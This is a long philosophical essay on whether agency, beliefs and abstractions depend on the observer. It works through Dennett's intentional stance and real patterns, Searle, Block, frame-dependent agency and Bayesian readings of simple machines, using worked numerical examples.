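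The authors caution that finding a world model in an agent's behaviour doesn't show that the agent uses it to plan, or what the agent knows in any deeper sense. Their proof also covers only agents that see the full state and do not act at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both restrictions for agents with $\delta$ below one half. The extended theorem applies even to an agent whose observations are always the same, because the goals refer to the real states of the world and the agent must still pick the better bet on its first move. After that it can act at random until it has made enough attempts, since there is no deadline. Cifuentes notes that if the goals referred only to what the agent observes, such an agent could be optimal without knowing anything about the world behind its observations.

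The model that an agent must have therefore depends on the terms someone uses to state its goals. Those terms are also very detailed. On the pixel board, the table would cover all 69 billion patterns, each with 36 possible cursor positions. The bound is loose for rare transitions, so an imperfect agent can be ignorant of some of them, but the theorem does not single out "top half" or any other coarse grouping. It gives a reason to expect agents with many long-term goals to know similar facts about their world, but not to summarise those facts in the same way.

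### Averaging over observers

In a footnote, Soto suggested removing the dependence on any one observer by calling an abstraction natural if it is, on average, a good summary for most observers and goals. He thought the average would be tricky to define, and of little use if observers' abstractions differed widely.

The pixel board shows why the average is tricky. Give all 69 billion target patterns equal weight, and let a player who can distinguish only the top and bottom halves choose the best single colour for each. On average it scores 21.34 out of 36. A player who can distinguish only the rim and the inner square averages 21.33. Any other division into two groups of 18, however scattered, does exactly as well as the halves. Giving more weight to simple rules would favour neat groupings over scattered ones, but then someone has to decide what counts as simple. *Contra Steiner on Too Many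 Natural Abstractions* proposes weights based on how efficiently each learning algorithm learns our universe. (As written, the weights are inversely proportional to efficiency, which would favour the worst learners and is presumably a slip.)

The philosopher Laura Franklin-Hall (2014), in *Natural kinds as categorical bottlenecks*, developed a similar idea for the categories of science. Philosophers call a category a *natural kind* if it seems to reflect a real division in the world, as biological species seem to and "animals born on a Tuesday" does not. On Franklin-Hall's account, a natural kind is a category that serves actual inquirers well and also serves most "neighboring agents", whose aims in inquiry and mental capacities differ somewhat from ours. She calls such categories bottlenecks because many different purposes lead to them. She rejects the simpler pragmatist view that natural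 kinds are whatever categories serve our aims, because on that view three ceiling fans and a particular geranium would form a natural kind if our only aim were to pick them out.

She gives two reasons why our universe has bottlenecks. First, features come in clusters. Bird-watchers, geneticists and people predicting the spread of disease can all use the division into species, because members of a species have so many features in common. Second, some things play a part in many systems. Neurons help to explain the behaviour of both snails and seals, so biologists with different questions need the concept of a neuron.

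Harwood's board has no clusters of this kind, since knowing that a pixel is in the top half doesn't help you tell whether it is on the rim. His game shows that observers with different goals can form different abstractions when the relevant features are independent. How often this happens outside the game depends on how strongly features cluster, which people have to check case by case. Franklin-Hall gives examples where they cluster poorly. Some features of the immune system vary widely within a species, and an animal's tooth wear can resemble that of another species living in the same place more than that of its own species. Scientists who studied only the effects of such features would probably want different categories.

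She also admits that it is hard to justify which features should count when looking for clusters, and she assumes that some features are real regardless of people's interests. Soto made a similar complaint about counting pressure's effects. For a gas, there is at least a physical test, such as whether a variable lasts, but it is less clear what the equivalent would be for biological categories.

The result also depends on who counts as a neighbour. Franklin-Hall varies only mental capacities and the aims of inquiry, so a practical wish to paint the rim white would not count as a relevant difference. She accepts that people determine both how to measure an agent's closeness to us and where to set the limit, which is why she calls her view anti-realist. An inquirer with all our aims except an interest in wombats is clearly closer to us than one who studies only the relative speeds of animals.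 She thinks people grasp such comparisons intuitively, just as they see that an ellipse is more like a circle than a square is, but intuition doesn't settle whether a honeybee is close enough to count.

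## Martians who predict people by physics alone

The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined inquirers whose minds differ from ours far more than those Franklin-Hall considered. They are Martians who understand people as easily as a good engineer understands a thermostat. They can follow every particle on Wall Street and predict days in advance which ink marks will appear on the tape that reports the closing Dow Jones average. They never need to suppose that a stockbroker wants or believes anything. If people have beliefs only because it is useful to treat them as believers, then people seem to have none from the Martians' point of view.

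Nozick raised the example of Martians who predict people by physics alone as an objection to the intentional stance, on which Soto later based his account of agency. Dennett replied in *True Believers* (1981) that the Martians would be missing something perfectly objective.

### Three stances

In the *physical stance*, a predictor works out what a thing is made of and what is acting on it, then applies the laws of physics. A cook does this when she predicts what will happen to a pot left on the burner. In the *design stance*, the predictor ignores the materials and assumes that the thing will work as designed. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. That method fails if the clock is full of liquid helium, and the predictor has to return to the physical stance.

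Someone using the *intentional stance* works out what a rational agent in the system's situation ought to believe and want, then predicts that the system will act accordingly. Dennett's main rule for beliefs is to ascribe every truth that is relevant to the system's interests and that its experience has made available. A false belief needs a special explanation, which usually consists mostly of true beliefs. For example, someone may believe a false rumour because he correctly believes that a clever friend told it to him and meant no deceit.

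The strategy works on people nearly all the time, and to some extent on clams, thermostats and chess computers. It even works on lightning. An electrician told Dennett that lightning wants the best way to ground, and that giving it a more obvious path can protect a water pump. This raises the worry that the strategy works on everything. Dennett's lectern behaves exactly like a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. He rules the lectern out because we already knew it would stay put and chose its beliefs and desires to fit.

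Assuming that a chess player wants to win makes his moves easier to predict. Suppose a position allows 36 legal moves, of which six are reasonable. An observer who knows only the rules has $\log_2 36$, or 5.17 bits, of uncertainty about the next move. If she assumes that her opponent wants to win, and he is equally likely to choose any of the six, her uncertainty falls to 2.58 bits. Assuming that the lectern has a goal doesn't reduce her uncertainty about what it will do.

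### The telephone call

Dennett imagines a contest between a Martian and a human. The telephone rings in Mrs Gardner's kitchen, and both hear her side of the conversation. She asks whether the caller is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner, then asks for a bottle of wine and tells the caller to drive carefully. The human predicts that a car will soon stop on the drive and that two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle.

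The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after calculating a vast number of physical interactions. These include the car's braking at an intersection five miles away, without which it would have hit another vehicle. The human's success looks like magic to him because, as far as he can tell, she knows nothing about the intersection, and he can't see how she knew that the person who got out at the wine shop would get back in.

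In another of Dennett's examples, the Martians watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors, and they correctly predict the movements of his fingers and the vibrations of his vocal cords. But countless other movements, by countless other people, would have had the same effect on the market. Dennett argues that Martians who don't notice this have missed a real pattern. In the terms used for the gas, "an order for 500 shares" is a macrostate. It groups microstates that look very different but lead to similar later events on the exchange, much as Shalizi and Moore group histories that give the same odds for the future.

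A patient enough Martian could find this group without the intentional stance. He could repeat his calculation with different finger movements and collect the ones that led the market to do the same thing. The example supports the claim that the pattern is there for the Martian to find, but that he could predict each event correctly without finding it. This is weaker than Dennett's claim that only the intentional stance can describe such patterns.

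Quantum uncertainty, which Dennett also sets aside as a minor complication, makes the order of collisions in a gas unpredictable almost at once. A Martian who had to obey quantum mechanics could probably predict the ink marks several days ahead only by giving odds. The human's prediction is less fragile because it doesn't depend on such details. If the traffic had been different, the driver would have braked somewhere else and still come home to dinner.

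### Five bars and some noise

Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) explains what it means for a pattern to exist whether or not anyone notices it. He had a computer program print six pictures, each with ten rows of ninety dots. In every row, groups of ten black dots alternate with groups of ten white ones, so each picture shows five black bars. The program also added random errors, at a different rate in most of the pictures.

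To send one of these pictures to someone else, a person could list the colour of every dot, which takes 900 bits. Dennett calls this list the *bit map*. She could also describe the bars and then say which dots are wrong. If a fraction $q$ of the dots are wrong, an efficient list of the errors takes about

$$900\,\big[-q\log_2 q-(1-q)\log_2(1-q)\big]$$

bits. For Dennett's six pictures this gives:

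| Picture | Wrong dots | Bits to list the errors | Saving compared with 900 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1% | 73 | 827 |
| B | 10% | 422 | 478 |
| A and C | 25% | 730 | 170 |
| E | 33% | 823 | 77 |
| F | 50% | 900 | 0 |

Describing the bars adds a small, fixed amount to the length of the message. Half the dots in picture F are wrong, so mentioning the bars makes the message slightly longer than the bit map, and nobody can see any bars in the picture.

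Dennett defines a pattern in some data as real if there is a description of the data shorter than the bit map, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". The last clause matters because a poor code can hide the saving. His example lists the wrong dots by number, and a number between 1 and 900 takes nearly 10 bits. This works well for the nine errors in picture D, but the 90 errors in picture B take about 883 bits and the 225 in picture A take more than 2,200, compared with 900 for the bit map. The figures in the table assume a code that numbers all the possible arrangements of errors and sends only the number of the right one.

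Ordinary software shows the same trend. The website Geometry Matters reproduces a test by the philosopher Tyler Millhouse in which six noisy pictures each take up 65 kilobytes before compression. The least noisy shrinks to 1 kilobyte, and the noisiest doesn't shrink at all.

### Jones, Brown and Ella

Two people can look at the same dots and rightly use different patterns. Dennett imagines Jones and Brown betting on the next dot in a series. Jones expects plain bars and accepts that he will often be wrong, as with picture E. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he is wrong only 5% of the time, but his predictions take much more work. Brown calls Jones's pattern a mere appearance, and Jones replies that he is getting rich by betting on it.

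Suppose each bet is a dollar at even odds. Jones wins 67 bets in 100 and gains 34 cents per bet on average, while Brown gains 90 cents. If Jones can place three bets in the time Brown takes to work out one, he earns $1.02 to Brown's 90 cents. A faster computer would make Brown's pattern the better choice, so the difference between the two men is computing power. People can also differ in their goals. Someone restoring a damaged picture wants only the bars, while someone checking the printer for faults wants to know where the errors are.

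In Dennett's more difficult case, Jones and Brown both predict Ella's behaviour from the intentional stance. They ascribe slightly different beliefs and desires to her, and both predict well. They usually agree, but occasionally they make different predictions, even about whether she will kill herself. Each is sometimes right when they disagree, and neither can find a pattern in his own mistakes. Dennett thinks there may then be no deeper fact about which of them has described her real beliefs.

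He may be right about that, but there could still be a better way to predict Ella than either scheme. Suppose the men answer 100 yes-or-no questions about what she will do, where each answer is equally likely in advance. They agree on 80 and are right about 72 of those. On the other 20, each is right half the time. Each man is therefore right 82% of the time, which leaves 0.68 bits of uncertainty per question. A third person who hears both predictions can be 90% confident when they agree and 50% confident when they disagree, which leaves an average of 0.58 bits. She knows more about Ella than either man does because each scheme leaves out something that the other contains.

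The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren*, a review of a later collection of Dennett's essays, describes a technique for building the smallest model that has all the predictive power a signal allows. It adds that nobody had yet proved this model unique, but Shalizi and Crutchfield have since done so for causal states. Two different schemes can therefore both be useful, but at most one can be the smallest complete predictor of the same readings.

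### A chess player made of squares

In the noisy pictures, people disagree about what to do with errors. Dennett also uses a world without errors, the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life. It is a grid of squares, each either on or off. Each square's next state depends on how many of its eight neighbours are on. If three are on, the square will be on at the next step. If two are on, it stays as it is. Otherwise, it will be off. Nothing is random or hidden, so anyone who applies the rule correctly can predict the grid's whole future.

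Strictly speaking, nothing in Life moves, since squares only turn on and off, but some arrangements of squares behave like objects. A *glider* is a group of five squares that recreates its own shape every four steps, one square further along a diagonal. After 400 steps it will therefore be 100 squares further along, although a stray square could destroy it before then. Working this out from the rule alone would take at least 10,000 updates, 400 for each of the 25 squares in and around the glider.

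Gliders and similar objects can serve as the parts of a general-purpose computer. Dennett quotes an estimate that a self-reproducing machine containing such a computer would cover about 10¹³ squares. At one millimetre per square, the screen would be about three kilometres wide. The computer could play chess against itself. An observer who applied the rule to find its next move would have to follow a few trillion squares through a few hundred thousand steps, or around 10¹⁸ updates. An observer who realised that it was playing chess could look for white's best move in her head.

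She would sometimes be wrong, because the program might play badly or debris might drift into the machine. But she and the patient observer watch the same squares under the same rule, with perfect information. The intentional stance lets her avoid nearly all the calculation.

### Two readings of Dennett

Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971) described a thing as an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of someone trying to explain and predict its behaviour. Some readers took this to mean that a creature could be a believer for one observer but not for a cleverer one. In 1981 Dennett admitted that he had invited this reading and said he wanted to discourage it. People can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but how well it would work is an objective fact.

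Writers on AI safety often take from Dennett the view that agency is relative to the observer. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a long summary by a research fellow at the Center on Long-Term Risk, holds that there is no observer-independent fact about whether a system is an agent. It adds that how well the intentional stance models the system for a given observer is an objective fact, which is close to Dennett's own view. But it uses the Martians to argue that people wouldn't really be believers to them, and Dennett introduced the Martians to reject that conclusion. A reader whose review is printed with the essay leaves out the objective fact and takes Dennett's real point to be that nothing, including us, is an agent as a matter of fact.

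According to the essay, a system stops looking like an agent once an engineer understands its mechanism perfectly, or at least agency becomes just one of several ways to model it. On Dennett's view, however, the engineer has gained a second way to predict the system, and the pattern she used before is still there.

Dennett calls his position a mild realism because it allows that some questions about belief have no answer. When people deceive themselves or seem to believe contradictory things, he thinks there may be no fact about exactly what they believe, just as nobody can draw the wiring diagram of a half-melted amplifier. The computer scientist John McCarthy made a similar point in *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979). He thought concepts like belief had meaning only within approximate theories, and that people unfairly rejected them for lacking a definition that works in every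 possible state of the world.

Soto's account fits either reading. Once his observers state their different limits, they have nothing left to disagree about. A Martian can accept that the intentional stance is useful to humans, just as a train passenger can accept that he is moving relative to the track.

### Searle's wall

Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, separates intrinsic features of the world from observer-relative ones. Green leaves carry out photosynthesis whatever anyone thinks, but a rock shaped like a chair doesn't function as a chair until someone uses it as one. Searle considers computation observer-relative too, because a computer's zeros and ones are physical states that someone has decided to count as zeros and ones. He claims that the wall behind him is running WordStar, an old word-processing program, because some pattern of movement among its molecules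 has the same structure as the program.

He was arguing against the idea that the brain is a computer, but his argument also threatens the intentional stance. If anyone can interpret a wall as running a program, they can presumably interpret it as a chess player too.

But to read the wall as running WordStar, someone would need to specify, moment by moment, which arrangement of molecules counts as which state of the program. To write that list, they would already have to know what WordStar does next, so the wall would no more help them predict WordStar than attributing desires to a lectern helps anyone predict the lectern. Millhouse (2021) turns this idea into a definition, on which a physical system instantiates a pattern well if a short program can compute a faithful interpretation of the system as having that pattern. A program that interprets the Life chess player would need to recognise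 a limited number of shapes, whereas one that interprets the wall would have to contain more or less the whole run of WordStar.

Searle expected someone to tighten the definition of computation to exclude the wall, but thought a deeper problem would remain. He agreed that people could discover patterns in the brain that match a program, though he held that such a pattern has no causal powers beyond those of the matter it occurs in, so it explains nothing about how the brain works.

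Dennett answers a similar worry with the example of a "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window. The sign would draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and changing its colour would affect the crowd less than changing its meaning. The usual test for a cause is to vary one thing and see what follows, and by that test what people believe about lunch makes a difference. This requires only that changes in meaning predict changes in the crowd better than changes in colour do, so it doesn't require any force beyond the physical ones.

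The remaining disagreement is about whether belief is more than a predictive pattern. In his reconstruction of Searle's argument, Preston notes that Searle considers mental content intrinsic to a state, but not computation. Searle would therefore expect there to be a fact about what Ella really believes, even when Jones and Brown predict equally well. Dennett's pictures and the Game of Life don't show that Searle is wrong, but they do suggest that observers can use a concept of agency without settling whether he is right.

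### A machine with every conversation in it

The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, objects from the opposite direction by describing a machine that behaves intelligently but isn't intelligent. Its programmers list every conversation two people could type in an hour in which one side's replies are sensible. To keep those replies consistent, they might choose whatever Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. It repeats this after each later sentence, matching everything typed so far.

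The machine is built to give a sensible reply to anything. Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because a programmer already thought of every clever remark it prints. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Block would call Martians intelligent even if their mental processes were quite different from ours. He claims only that some processes, such as looking up a stored answer, don't count as intelligence.

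This is a problem for Dennett, who says that anything we can predict well from the intentional stance is a believer in the fullest sense. Someone chatting with the machine would predict its replies very well by supposing it was Aunt Bertha.

A defender can point out that nobody could build a machine that looks up every reply in a list. If the questioner types just 100 words, each from a vocabulary of 1,000, there are 10³⁰⁰ possible inputs, against about 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. A brain has a finite number of cells, so it must produce its replies from something far more compact than a list. In practice, then, conversational ability is strong evidence about what is inside a system. Dennett makes a related argument about thermostats. The control unit of a simple thermostat would work just as well on a water tank, so its states could be about water as easily as about heat. As a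 system gains more senses and more ways to act, fewer such substitutions are possible, and its behaviour puts tighter limits on how it can be organised inside.

Block's example still works, because he is testing a definition and only needs the machine to be possible in principle. It shows that good predictions from the intentional stance don't guarantee intelligence. Such predictions could still be enough for a weaker notion of agency, on which the machine counts as an agent for someone who can only exchange typed messages with it. Anyone who could open it up and watch it search the list would have a better explanation, and would look for the intelligence in the programmers.

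### Who observes the observers

If things are agents only because some observer treats them as agents, we also have to explain what makes something an observer. If an observer must be an agent, then a second observer has to treat the first as an agent, a third has to treat the second as one, and so on without end.

Searle makes the same complaint about computation in the brain. An ordinary computer has a user who interprets its states, and he asks who the brain's user is. Dennett's standard answer is to divide the work among ever simpler parts. A part that multiplies six by eight relies on one that adds, which relies on parts that only switch between two states. Searle replies that someone still has to decide that these states are zeros and ones.

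Dennett noticed a version of the problem in his own story. The Martian makes a bet with a human being, so he already treats her as someone who believes her prediction and wants to win. Dennett concludes that the Martians could fail to recognise people as intentional systems but couldn't lack the concept, because beings who observe, predict and communicate must see themselves that way. His argument shows why the intentional stance is hard for such beings to avoid, but it doesn't stop the regress, because it starts with beings that already observe and predict.

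The regress is a serious objection only to the claim that agency needs someone to ascribe it. Mild realism doesn't make that claim, because it counts a pattern as real if a shorter description exists, whether or not anyone writes it down. An observer can also be much simpler than an agent. Rovelli's piston carries information about a gas because of how the two interact, without anyone interpreting it. For this purpose, a list of sensors and a limit on calculation are enough to specify an observer, whether or not it has beliefs.

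### Which language to count in

Dennett's test compares the lengths of descriptions, and length depends on the language. In one of his examples, someone splits a picture into groups of four dots and writes each group as a single symbol. The ten-dot bars no longer line up with the groups, so the symbols look random to a reader, but the bars are still there and a short program could recover them. In his other example, a language names the pictures "A" to "F", so even the random one takes only a letter to describe. Dennett answers that a general system needs a name for every possible picture, and that the longest of these names would need 900 bits.

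That reply has a gap, because names can differ in length. Suppose a message that starts with 0 means picture F, and a message that starts with 1 means that a full bit map follows. This language can describe any picture, using one bit for picture F and 901 for each of the others. Taken literally, Dennett's definition now implies that picture F contains a real pattern.

Mathematicians have a partial answer. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of some data is the length of the shortest program that produces it. If $K_1(x)$ and $K_2(x)$ are the complexities of data $x$ in two general-purpose programming languages, then

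$$|K_1(x)-K_2(x)|\le c,$$

where $c$ depends on the languages but not on the data. It is roughly the length of a program that translates one language into the other. For years of someone's behaviour, $c$ will usually be small in comparison with the data. For a picture of 900 dots it could easily be larger than the whole picture. Manolo Martínez and a co-author base their criterion for real patterns on a conditional version, which measures the shortest program for some data when other information is already available. In a measure of this kind, an observer's background knowledge can be an explicit part of the calculation.

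Another answer is to require that patterns predict something new. The philosophers James Ladyman and Don Ross propose this in *Every Thing Must Go* (2007), which extends Dennett's idea to everything that exists. They say a real pattern must support predictions beyond the data in which someone found it, and some physically possible device must be able to make those predictions. The pattern must also do something that no simpler pattern could do. The one-bit name for picture F fails because it doesn't help predict the next picture. The bars in picture D pass because anyone who has seen them can make a good guess at the next row.

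Their standard covers devices whose senses and computing power differ from ours, but not a Martian whose calculations no physical device could carry out. The standard doesn't pick out a single pattern. Critics have objected that people can divide the same data into pattern and noise in infinitely many ways. Anyone who used most of these divisions to bet on new data would lose money, but Jones and Brown could both still make a profit.

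*Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, a more recent paper, argues that people extract real patterns from sensory data when they learn and update their internal models of the world. This could explain why people with similar senses see the same objects and agents, but it gives less reason to expect that Martians would see them too.

### Agency as a predictive gain

For an observer with specified sensors, means of control and computing power, a thing can count as an agent to the extent that ascribing beliefs and desires to it improves her predictions over the best she could otherwise make within those limits. Ascribing them to the lectern doesn't help at all, since "it will stay where it is" is already a perfect prediction. Ascribing them to a thermostat helps a householder a little, and an engineer who knows the mechanism hardly at all. Ascribing them to the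 Life chess player greatly helps anyone who can't compute 10¹⁸ updates before the next move.

This makes agency a matter of degree, which agrees with Dennett's remark that there is no magic moment between a simple thermostat and us. It also implies that Martians with unlimited computing power gain nothing from the intentional stance, whatever they apply it to. If they were limited to a million steps of calculation per prediction, they would gain from using it on Mrs Gardner's caller, as people do.

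How useful a concept is depends on the question as well as the observer. The intentional stance is a good guide to whether the broker will order 500 shares, but it is almost useless for predicting which way his little finger will bend. An observer who cared only about the finger would have little reason to think of him as an agent, much as Soto's observer had little use for pressure when she wanted to find one molecule. Whoever measures the gain also has to decide where the system ends and which variables describe it, and check that the predictions still work in new situations.

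## A thermostat and the choices behind calling it an agent

Before anyone can say how much a householder gains by supposing that a thermostat wants the room at 20°, they have to decide which parts belong to the thermostat and what counts as wanting something. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that such decisions are arbitrary and determine whether the thermostat is an agent.

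*Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) sets three conditions for agency. An agent must be an individual distinct from its surroundings, it must be a source of activity, and it must regulate that activity in relation to norms, so that some outcomes count as better for it than others. Abel and colleagues adapt this definition and split the last condition into having a goal and adapting to inputs in pursuit of it. A system must meet all four of the resulting conditions to be an agent. A *frame* is the set of choices someone makes to apply these conditions: a boundary, a list of causal variables, a standard for goals and a standard for adaptation.

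### Four choices about one thermostat

The thermostat's output is an electrical signal if we draw the boundary around its sensor and switch, and heat if we include the heater as well. Abel and colleagues borrow an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, in which a stick may count as part of the person holding it or part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing with it. They add that in reinforcement learning, where AI programs learn from rewards, moving the boundary can change which behaviour is optimal.

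To illustrate the source of action, the paper contrasts a bird flapping its wings with a wall knocked over by a wrecking ball. The wall moves, but the energy came from the ball. A thermostat is a less clear case, because its switch starts the heating but the power comes from elsewhere. The paper relies on work by Zachary Kenton and co-authors, who found that whether something counts as the source of an action depends on which variables a causal model contains.

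Goals cause the most trouble. Abel and colleagues imagine a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°, and point out that someone could say it wants the room at 20°. Someone could also say that a rock wants to roll downhill, or wants to convince everyone that it is a rock. In reinforcement learning, a goal usually takes the form of a reward function $r(s,a)$, which gives a number for each action $a$ in each situation $s$. The best behaviour is the one with the highest expected total,

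$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

where $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If $r$ is zero everywhere, the total is zero whatever the system does, so every behaviour is optimal. A working thermostat, a broken one and one wired backwards all pursue this goal perfectly, and watching them for longer would not rule it out. Researchers who infer goals from behaviour therefore have to add a principle of their own, such as a preference for simple reward functions.

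Whether a thermostat adapts also depends on what counts as adaptation. A working thermostat changes its output when the temperature changes, which is enough if any change in output counts. But it follows the same rule all winter, so it does not adapt if adapting means changing the rule.

### Relative to an observer or to a definition

Of these choices, the boundary is most like a frame of reference for velocity. Someone who knows how fast a train is moving can convert a passenger's velocity relative to the carriage into his velocity relative to the track. Similarly, someone who knows that the heater's power is two kilowatts can convert "on for half an hour" at the narrow boundary into one kilowatt-hour of heat at the wide one. But people who draw different boundaries are asking about different systems, so their answers can differ without conflicting. Abel and colleagues accept that the boundary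 may seem different in kind from the other conditions, and say that their argument does not rest on it alone.

No rule of this sort connects one standard for goals with another. A thermostat that has a goal by a lenient standard may or may not have one by a strict standard. Two people who argue about whether the broken thermostat wants 20° may agree about everything it does and would do. Their dispute is like the one about the die leaning against a wall, where the players needed a rule for what counts as a "throw".

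Abel and colleagues say they have neither a rigorous definition of a frame nor a formal proof, so someone may yet find a conversion rule. For now, a frame has to include "a principle for isolating whether the system is meaningfully pursuing a goal", which is most of a definition of having a goal. Saying that agency depends on the frame is therefore close to saying that whether something is an agent depends on what "agent" means, and the same is true of most words. They expect their conclusion to hold however people define agency, because any definition will need choices like these. That may be right, but it doesn't show that agency depends on the observer.

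Some answers are also the same under both standards for adaptation. The broken thermostat's output never changes, so it doesn't adapt even by the lenient standard. Since an agent has to meet all four conditions, it isn't an agent, whatever goals someone attributes to it. The rock is harder to exclude on this ground, because its path changes with the slope.

On this argument, goals really depend on an observer if the standard for having them refers to one. Abel and colleagues suggest that Dennett's test could be used to choose frames, by favouring those that predict or explain best. Whether the thermostat has a goal would then depend on the predictor's sensors and computing power, as Soto thought. But that dependence would come from Dennett's standard, and someone could avoid it by adopting a different one.

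### A boundary that the cell makes

Barandiaran and colleagues instead define agency as an autonomous organisation that adaptively regulates its coupling with its environment and helps to sustain itself by doing so. In a bacterium, chemical reactions build the membrane, and the membrane keeps the chemicals close enough together to react. Half of the cell would not keep itself going, even if an observer drew a line around it. On this view, the cell produces its own boundary and the observer only has to find it.

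Its supporters say something similar about goals. *Agency From a Radical Embodied Standpoint* argues that an agent's goals must be intrinsic and provide a standard for judging its actions. *Pregnant Agencies* adds that a system with norms from outside would be "heteronomous", or governed by something else. Sugar is good for *E. coli* because the cell needs food to go on existing. If the cell swam towards something it couldn't digest, it would be making a mistake by this standard, even if an observer had predicted every turn.

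A thermostat meets neither condition. A factory made its casing, a resident set it to 20°, and the thermostat is no worse off if the room is cold. The definition doesn't exclude all non-living things, though. Barandiaran and colleagues regard even very simple proto-cells as genuine agents.

It is harder to apply when one living thing contains another. *Motility Control of Symbionts and Organelles by the Eukaryotic Cell* applies the same criteria to complex cells, whose moving parts can include other organisms. A mitochondrion, the part of a cell that supplies most of its energy, has its own easily found membranes but gets most of its proteins from the rest of the cell, so the membranes do not determine whether it is an individual.

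People still have to decide to use the word "agent" for things that sustain themselves, and a heating engineer might prefer another definition. But once they have decided, biochemistry settles most of what Abel and colleagues leave open. The argument is weaker when it moves from "this keeps the cell going" to "this is good for the cell". Barrett, in *The Normative Turn in Enactive Theory*, finds a "problematic ambiguity" in how enactivism, as this school of thought is known, defines value and norms. A candle flame also keeps itself going, by melting wax and drawing in air, but few people would say that wax is good for the flame. An enactivist can answer that the flame doesn't regulate what it does, but then the argument depends mostly on regulation.

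### A counting machine and three sets of beliefs

Martin Biehl, Simon McGregor, Nathaniel Virgo and others leave the choices to the observer and ask which ones a system's workings allow. *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021) begins with beliefs. One of its examples is a machine with two counters, $i$ and $j$, both starting at 1. It receives a series of signals, each of them, say, red or black. Each red signal adds one to $i$, each black signal adds one to $j$, and the machine does nothing else.

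An observer can treat the counters as a record of beliefs about where the signals come from. Bayes' rule gives the correct way to update such beliefs. If $p(h)$ is the probability of a hypothesis $h$ before a signal $s$, the probability afterwards is

$$p(h \mid s) = \frac{p(h)\,p(s \mid h)}{\sum_{h'} p(h')\,p(s \mid h')} .$$

A reading of the machine assigns probabilities to the hypotheses for each state of the counters. The reading is *consistent* if, whenever a signal moves the machine to a new state, that state's probabilities are the ones Bayes' rule gives.

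One consistent reading is that the signals come from tossing a coin with a red side and a black side, with every possible bias equally likely at first. The chance that the next signal is red is then $i/(i+j)$. Another is that the coin lands red either 75% or 25% of the time. Each red signal then triples the odds that the coin favors red, and each black signal divides them by three. Starting from even odds, three reds and a black make the odds 9 to 1, so the chance that the next signal is red is 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25, or 70%. An observer can add a third reading, that someone is dealing from a shuffled pack of 26 red and 26 black cards.

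| What the machine "believes" about the signals | Chance of red after 3 reds and 1 black | Chance of red after 19 reds and 17 blacks |
|---|---|---|
| A coin of unknown bias | 67% | 53% |
| A coin that lands red 75% or 25% of the time | 70% | 70% |
| A shuffled pack of cards | 48% | 44% |

The machine's workings fit all three readings equally well. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor say that nothing in its internal dynamics can show which is correct, though its designer's intentions might. A consistent reading can also be wrong about the world. After 19 reds and 17 blacks the coin looks nearly fair, yet under the second reading the odds are 9 to 1 that it favours red, because that reading's hypotheses don't include a fair coin.

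The counters allow so many readings because they are a summary statistic for the bias of a coin, so an observer can start from any initial probabilities. A machine with less memory allows fewer readings. Another of the paper's machines stores only the difference between the two counts. After one red and one black it returns to its starting state, so any beliefs assigned to it must also return to their starting values. An observer can still consistently read this machine as choosing between the 75% and 25% coins, but not as estimating an unknown bias, because someone doing that would have learned from the two tosses that the coin is probably not very lopsided.

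Noise is a problem for the definition. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor show that if a machine with separate, countable states can jump from any state to any other on any signal, however rarely, the only consistent interpretations of it are trivial ones in which beliefs never change. Real devices and cells are noisy, so applying the definition to them will probably require a version that tolerates small errors.

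### Adding actions and a goal

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, extend the method to machines that act. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a task in which the state of the world is partly hidden and rewards depend on that state and on the action taken. Write $m$ for the machine's state, $\psi(m)$ for the beliefs that the reading assigns to it, $\pi^*$ for the rule that picks the best action for any beliefs, and $\omega(m)$ for what the machine actually does. Besides updating by Bayes' rule, the machine must satisfy

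$$\omega(m) = \pi^*(\psi(m))$$

in every state. Biehl and Virgo propose calling the machine and the task together an agent. The machine never receives the rewards, and the hidden state needn't exist outside the reading.

Suppose the counting machine also guesses the next signal, showing "red" if it has received more reds than blacks and "black" otherwise. If it believes the signals come from a coin of unknown bias and wants to guess correctly, these are its best guesses. But if it believes they come from the pack of cards, more reds so far mean fewer reds left, so "red" is more likely to be wrong. The same guesses are then best if it wants to guess wrongly. Someone who knew the machine's beliefs could work out which goal it had, but its workings do not determine what it believes.

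Biehl and Virgo assume that the observer already knows the machine's dynamics and ask whether beliefs and goals fit those dynamics. Unlike Dennett's test, theirs doesn't depend on better predictions, so even Nozick's Martians could apply it.

### Judging by behaviour alone

An observer often can't see inside a system. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) assumes that she knows only how the system would respond to every possible series of inputs. She imagines an environment for it in which some event counts as success. The system behaves as if it believed it was in that environment and had success as its goal if no other behaviour would give it a better chance of succeeding at least once.

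Every system passes this test for some environment. If success is impossible whatever the system does, all behaviours are equally good, as with the zero reward function. A stricter test requires an environment in which the system's behaviour is the only optimal one. McGregor and colleagues prove that a behaviour passes the stricter test exactly when it is deterministic, meaning that it involves no randomness.

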